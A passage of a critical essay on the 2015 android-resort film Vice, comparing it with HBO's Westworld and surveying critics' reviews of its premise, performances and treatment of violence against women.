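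Joy also heard Michaels's defence of the reset from people she liked. She told /Film in *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy* that they shrugged off scenes she had written as tragic, because the hosts would be wiped and put back in the park the next day.

The two resorts control their androids differently. Moria Reviews lists three safeguards in the series: a built-in device that stops hosts from leaving, programming that prevents them from harming humans, and a spoken phrase that switches them off. The reviewer argues that any sane designer would have included these, and that they would have ended *Vice* in about fifteen minutes. The argument overlooks Kelly's fail-safe, but that device protects only Michaels. He otherwise relies on guards and on the artificials' ignorance, so they can revolt as soon as they remember. The hosts in *Westworld* must remember and also overcome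 their programming, which keeps them from successfully resisting rape as well. Their awakening takes a ten-episode season, and the park's founder, Robert Ford, turns out to have planned it. Kelly's awakening begins by accident, and her maker is dead before the uprising starts.

The writers of the *Westworld* series began work well before they could have seen *Vice*, though Moria Reviews jokes that they might have used it as a template for what to avoid. HBO committed to a pilot in August 2013, according to BroadwayWorld's *HBO Picks Up WESTWORLD Pilot from J.J. Abrams & Jonathan Nolan* (2013), nearly five months before *Vice* was announced. It formally ordered the pilot in July 2014, according to SpoilerTV's *Westworld* (2014). By then Miller had started shooting *Vice*. Latin Post's *HBO ‘Westworld’* (2014) places the pilot shoot in August, and a call sheet at Santa Clarita Valley History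 In Pictures shows that filming continued on 8 September. HBO ordered the full series on 17 November, two months before *Vice* reached cinemas. We Got This Covered (2014) reported at the time that the story would take the robots' point of view.

Whether *Vice* influenced the later episodes is less clear. Malay Mail (2016) reported that filming resumed in April 2016 after a halt that gave Nolan and Joy time to finish the last four scripts, so they could have seen *Vice* before the season was complete, but there is no evidence that they did. There is also no evidence that Fabrizio and Passmore took anything from HBO's project, although its official description, "a dark odyssey about the dawn of artificial consciousness and the future of sin", was public before *Vice* was announced.

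The 1973 film is enough to explain the likeness. Nolan and Joy both name it as their starting point. Nolan says that when the producer J.J. Abrams, who had wanted to remake the film for more than 20 years, first approached them about the series, he suggested that they consider the hosts' perspective.

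## Why critics rejected the film, and the few who did not

### The scores

Of the 26 critics' reviews of *Vice* collected by Rotten Tomatoes, one (4%) is positive, and the average rating is 2.7 out of 10, according to Apple TV's *Vice* page. Metacritic gives the film a weighted average of 17 out of 100, based on ratings from 14 critics.

The 4% is the share of reviews that were favourable. Rotten Tomatoes classes each review as either favourable or unfavourable, so a film that every critic found slightly disappointing could score 0%. A second favourable review would have roughly doubled the figure for *Vice*. The two average scores better show how much critics disliked the film, and both are very low.

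The one favourable review may be Dread Central's *Vice (2015)*, whose reviewer thought Willis played the villain "to perfection" and liked Jane even more, but found the film only mildly interesting and called it "so-so". Or it may be the New York Post's, whose critic called *Vice* "an intriguing sci-fi thriller" that doesn't do enough with its ideas, according to an early copy of the film's Rotten Tomatoes page. Both are guesses, because Rotten Tomatoes can count a middling review as either favourable or unfavourable.

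### The wasted premise

Many of the critics who disliked *Vice* liked its premise. Richard Roeper of the Chicago Sun-Times gave the film one and a half stars out of four and called it a wasted opportunity. He thought Miller more or less gave up on the android's growing humanity once the gunfire started. Justin Chang of Variety found the film relentlessly mediocre and thought it hardly explored its ideas amid the explanations and gunfights. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, listed the concept as the film's strength and the story, script and acting as its weaknesses.

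The Playlist's reviewer gave the film an F but was the most specific about what it lacked. The reviewer compared the artificials to minor characters in a video game, and wondered what they do while the console is off and what would happen if they learned they existed for someone's sick pleasure. Kelly's life behind the bar begins to answer the first question, and her escape could have answered the second. Simmons, in Kicking the Seat's *Vice (2015)*, estimated that the film spends about ten minutes on the morality of the resort before Kelly becomes interchangeable with any other fugitive.

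Critics disagreed about who or what was to blame. JoBlo's Chris Bumbray, who gave the film 4 out of 10, thought it could have been a "cool little revenge flick" with more money, a rewrite and a bigger part for Jane. PopOptiq's *Vice* (2015) also mentions the small budget, but its reviewer blames only Miller and the writers. Simmons accused the filmmakers of laziness. In *VICE, Sexism Is Only Its First Offense*, ScreenAnarchy's Peter Martin pointed out that too many good films have been made cheaply for the budget to be the whole explanation.

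Martin is right. A small budget can explain the empty streets and how little the audience sees of the resort. But a scene in which Kelly tries to make sense of what she is needs only a room and an actor or two, and *Vice* already has many scenes of people talking in rooms.

### Dialogue, sets and performances

The most common complaint about the film's craft was its expository dialogue. The Playlist's reviewer described a technician explaining the resort's technology to another technician, who must already know it. Slant Magazine's reviewer thought the writers addressed every line to the audience, as if the premise were too complicated to follow. Roeper, Slant and PopOptiq all singled out the same clichéd scene, in which the captain warns Roy that he is close to losing his badge. Roeper wondered how the two actors got through it without laughing.

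The sets divided reviewers a little more. The A.V. Club's *The bargain-bin sci-fi thriller Vice proves bad doesn’t have to be boring* describes fluorescent lights glued to the walls, and Warburton, in The Upcoming's *Vice*, saw tawdry film sets that didn't feel lived in. Roger Moore of Roger's Movie Nation admired the control rooms and thought Miller got quite a lot of film for his money. Film Yap's reviewer had a more serious objection, that Miller shot the resort and the ruined city the same way, so viewers can't easily tell them apart. The sameness helps the opening surprise, but afterwards it makes Kelly's escape hard to follow and removes the contrast between the paradise Michaels sells and the city that suffers for it.

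Almost every critic thought Willis looked bored. Roeper called his performance one of the most uninspired of his career, and Warburton noted that he barely raises his voice above a whisper even when a scene needs urgency. Chang thought casting him as a villain could have been fun. Moore was kinder and credited Willis with at least hiding any embarrassment.

Many reviewers also guessed how long Willis had worked on the film. Simmons joked that it was a few hours, and Bumbray doubted it was more than a day. The Dissolve and Film Yap suggested a day or two, Starburst's *Vice* a spare weekend, Moria Reviews a few days and The Playlist a week. None cites a shooting schedule, and they based their guesses on how seldom Willis leaves his office, where even his final confrontation with Kelly takes place.

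Jane's performance got the best reviews. Moore thought he delivered a one-liner as well as Willis, and Bumbray called him the best thing in the film. The Playlist's reviewer thought Jane had recognised how bland the project was and deliberately gone beyond self-parody. Anderson, who gave the film one star out of four, also compared the performance to a parody but meant it as a criticism. The two seem to have noticed the same mannerisms but disagreed about whether they were entertaining.

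Childers has more to do than either man, but reviewers wrote less about her acting. Martin had admired her in the horror film *We Are What We Are* but found her stiff here. He suspected that Miller had told her to act like a robot, although artificials are supposed to have human emotions. If so, it was a bad mistake, because the story depends on Kelly seeming no different from a human. Bumbray, though, found her easy to sympathise with.

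### The critics who enjoyed it

Ignatiy Vishnevetsky of The A.V. Club gave *Vice* a C but enjoyed it. He called it "crummy and artless in a way that’s intrinsically watchable", best seen on a worn-out rental tape or late at night in a hotel. Much of his pleasure came from Thomas Jane's performance as Roy, whose tics and awkward pauses reminded him of the eccentric actor Gary Busey. He found Jane's behaviour so unnatural that he half expected Roy to turn out to be a robot too.

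Vishnevetsky also saw two subjects in the premise. One was open-world games, in which players roam a city and can attack anyone they meet, and the other was the economics of resorts in poor countries. The city around Vice needs the resort for jobs and income, although the resort's violent customers have nearly destroyed it. This second reading explains why the authorities protect a business that makes their own city worse, which the comparison with games does not. But Vishnevetsky credits the premise with these ideas more than he credits the finished film, in which he found no hint of satire. Slant's reviewer, who hated the film, also found none.

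Other reviewers offered fainter praise. *Vice Is Purely Predictable A.I. Fluff* credits Miller with some skill at camera tricks and recommends the film for a Saturday night on the Syfy channel. Film Yap's reviewer could imagine a crowd enjoying the film, but only by jeering at it.

### Whether the film exploits the abuse it condemns

Some critics thought *Vice* was itself abusive. Martin objected to two early scenes of "repulsive violence against women", presumably the attack on Kelly and Melissa and the rape that Roy interrupts. He noted that the customers are in practice well-off men whose fantasies mostly involve hurting women. He thought the filmmakers could have redeemed those scenes by commenting on the sexism in them, but didn't seem to notice it.

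Common Sense Media's *Vice*, a review for parents, advises skipping the film because of its poor quality and violence against women. The text is nearly identical to Anderson's, so he probably wrote both, and they count as one opinion. Anderson argues that it makes no difference that the victims are robots or that the heroes are outraged, because the violence is still on screen and the film "can't seem to get enough" of it. Slant's reviewer similarly accuses Miller of using the premise as an excuse to linger in a strip club.

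Simmons felt uneasy whenever a leering man hit or insulted Kelly, and thought Miller lacked the skill to separate motivation from exploitation. He accepted that the brutality is there to show what kind of people she is up against. A defender of these scenes could also argue that viewers have to see what the customers do to understand why the resort should close.

Anderson's argument goes too far. If the heroes' outrage could never justify showing an attack, no director could justify showing a rape or murder in order to condemn it. Whether such a scene is justified depends on how the director stages the violence and how the rest of the film treats it.

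The opening attack is defensible by that test. Moria Reviews, which is scathing about most of the film, calls it a great hook. Viewers do not yet know that the man with the gun is a customer, so the scene does not invite them to share his enjoyment. The bystanders who do nothing seem callous at first. Once viewers learn that the street is inside the resort, where nobody has any reason to help, the bystanders' inaction becomes part of the case against the resort.

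The rest of the film gives the defence less support. If the violence is meant to show the customers' guilt, Miller should have been curious about them, but reviewers remember them only as goons, sadists and rich men. Vishnevetsky describes them strangling passers-by and hanging around fetish clubs. The audience sees what they do to women but doesn't learn why they came to want it or how they justify it to themselves afterwards.

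Roy's behaviour is also a problem. Warburton mentions his comic reactions to fake breasts in the neon bars. Ogling is far less serious than murder, but these jokes encourage the audience to enjoy looking at women's bodies in a film about men who treat women as entertainment. To criticise the customers' attitude, the director would have needed to notice that Roy shares a little of it.

Another of Warburton's examples works better as a defence of the film. An engineer cheerfully tells a colleague that an artificial has been living the same day over and over, while she sits there and understands him. He feels free to say it because he is about to erase her memory. Warburton takes this as a sign that the writers cannot handle non-human suffering. But the scene also criticises the resort more sharply than another assault would have. It shows how the reset has made the engineer cruel, since he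 never has to face anyone who remembers what he said.

Martin and Simmons admit that the film's other faults affected their judgement. Martin says he often overlooks racism and sexism in action films if the action is exciting enough, and might have done so here. That weakens his objection, because a better car chase would not make an assault scene less exploitative. Simmons says he might have felt less contempt for the nastier scenes if the rest had not been so bland. This is a fair point if he means that a better film would have given those scenes a purpose. If Miller had followed how Kelly lives with her memories, the attacks would have been part of her story. Instead, he uses them to start the plot, then moves on to the chase.

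A film can condemn the abuse it shows, and *Vice* does so in its first scenes. Its later scenes neglect both the customers and the effect on their victims, which makes the charge of exploitation hard to dismiss. Roeper and Vishnevetsky don't raise the charge, though, and Starburst's reviewer, writing about the British DVD, thought the film would waste viewers' time but not necessarily offend them.

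### Kelly and the men around her

The critic Brian Tallerico objected less to what men do to Kelly than to what happens after she becomes self-aware. He observed that the story is about giving a life and personality to a woman whom men made for other men to abuse, yet she does not become confident or purposeful. She goes back to her male creator and then needs a man to save her. Tallerico complained that when Miller finally gives her something to do, she becomes a generic tough action heroine.

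Much of the plot supports his view. Evan chose Kelly's face and body to replace his wife, and she learns this only when he tells her. James supplies her escape route, her fighting skills come from an upgrade rather than from learning, and Roy, rather than Kelly, fires the shot at Michaels.

But Tallerico overstates how helpless Kelly is without Roy. She breaks out of the laboratory alone, knocks Roy unconscious when he tries to arrest Evan, and turns down a safe way out of the city. Her final plan also depends on Michaels mistaking her for a failed assassin who needs rescuing while she distracts him. Tallerico also thought Roy was almost irrelevant to the story, which is hard to reconcile with Kelly needing him. The Playlist's reviewer, by contrast, complained that Roy becomes a "mindless grunt" in Kelly's revenge.

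Kelly makes the important decisions in the film, but men provide most of what she needs to carry them out. With little rewriting, she could have worked out from her own memories how the resort operates, or persuaded Melissa to help her, so that the women the customers had attacked planned the revolt together.

### Later attention

In January 2015, some critics were already comparing *Vice* unfavorably with HBO's forthcoming *Westworld*. Bumbray expected the series to handle much of the same material better, and PopOptiq's reviewer told readers to watch it instead. Moria Reviews compared the two after the series had ended.

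In *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema*, Jones (2025) groups gynoids, robots made to look like women, into types that include the girlfriend, the deadly seductress and Galatea, named after the statue in the Greek myth whose sculptor falls in love with her before she comes to life. Kelly, the android in *Vice*, would fit the last type best, although Evan already loved a real woman when he made Kelly as a copy of her.
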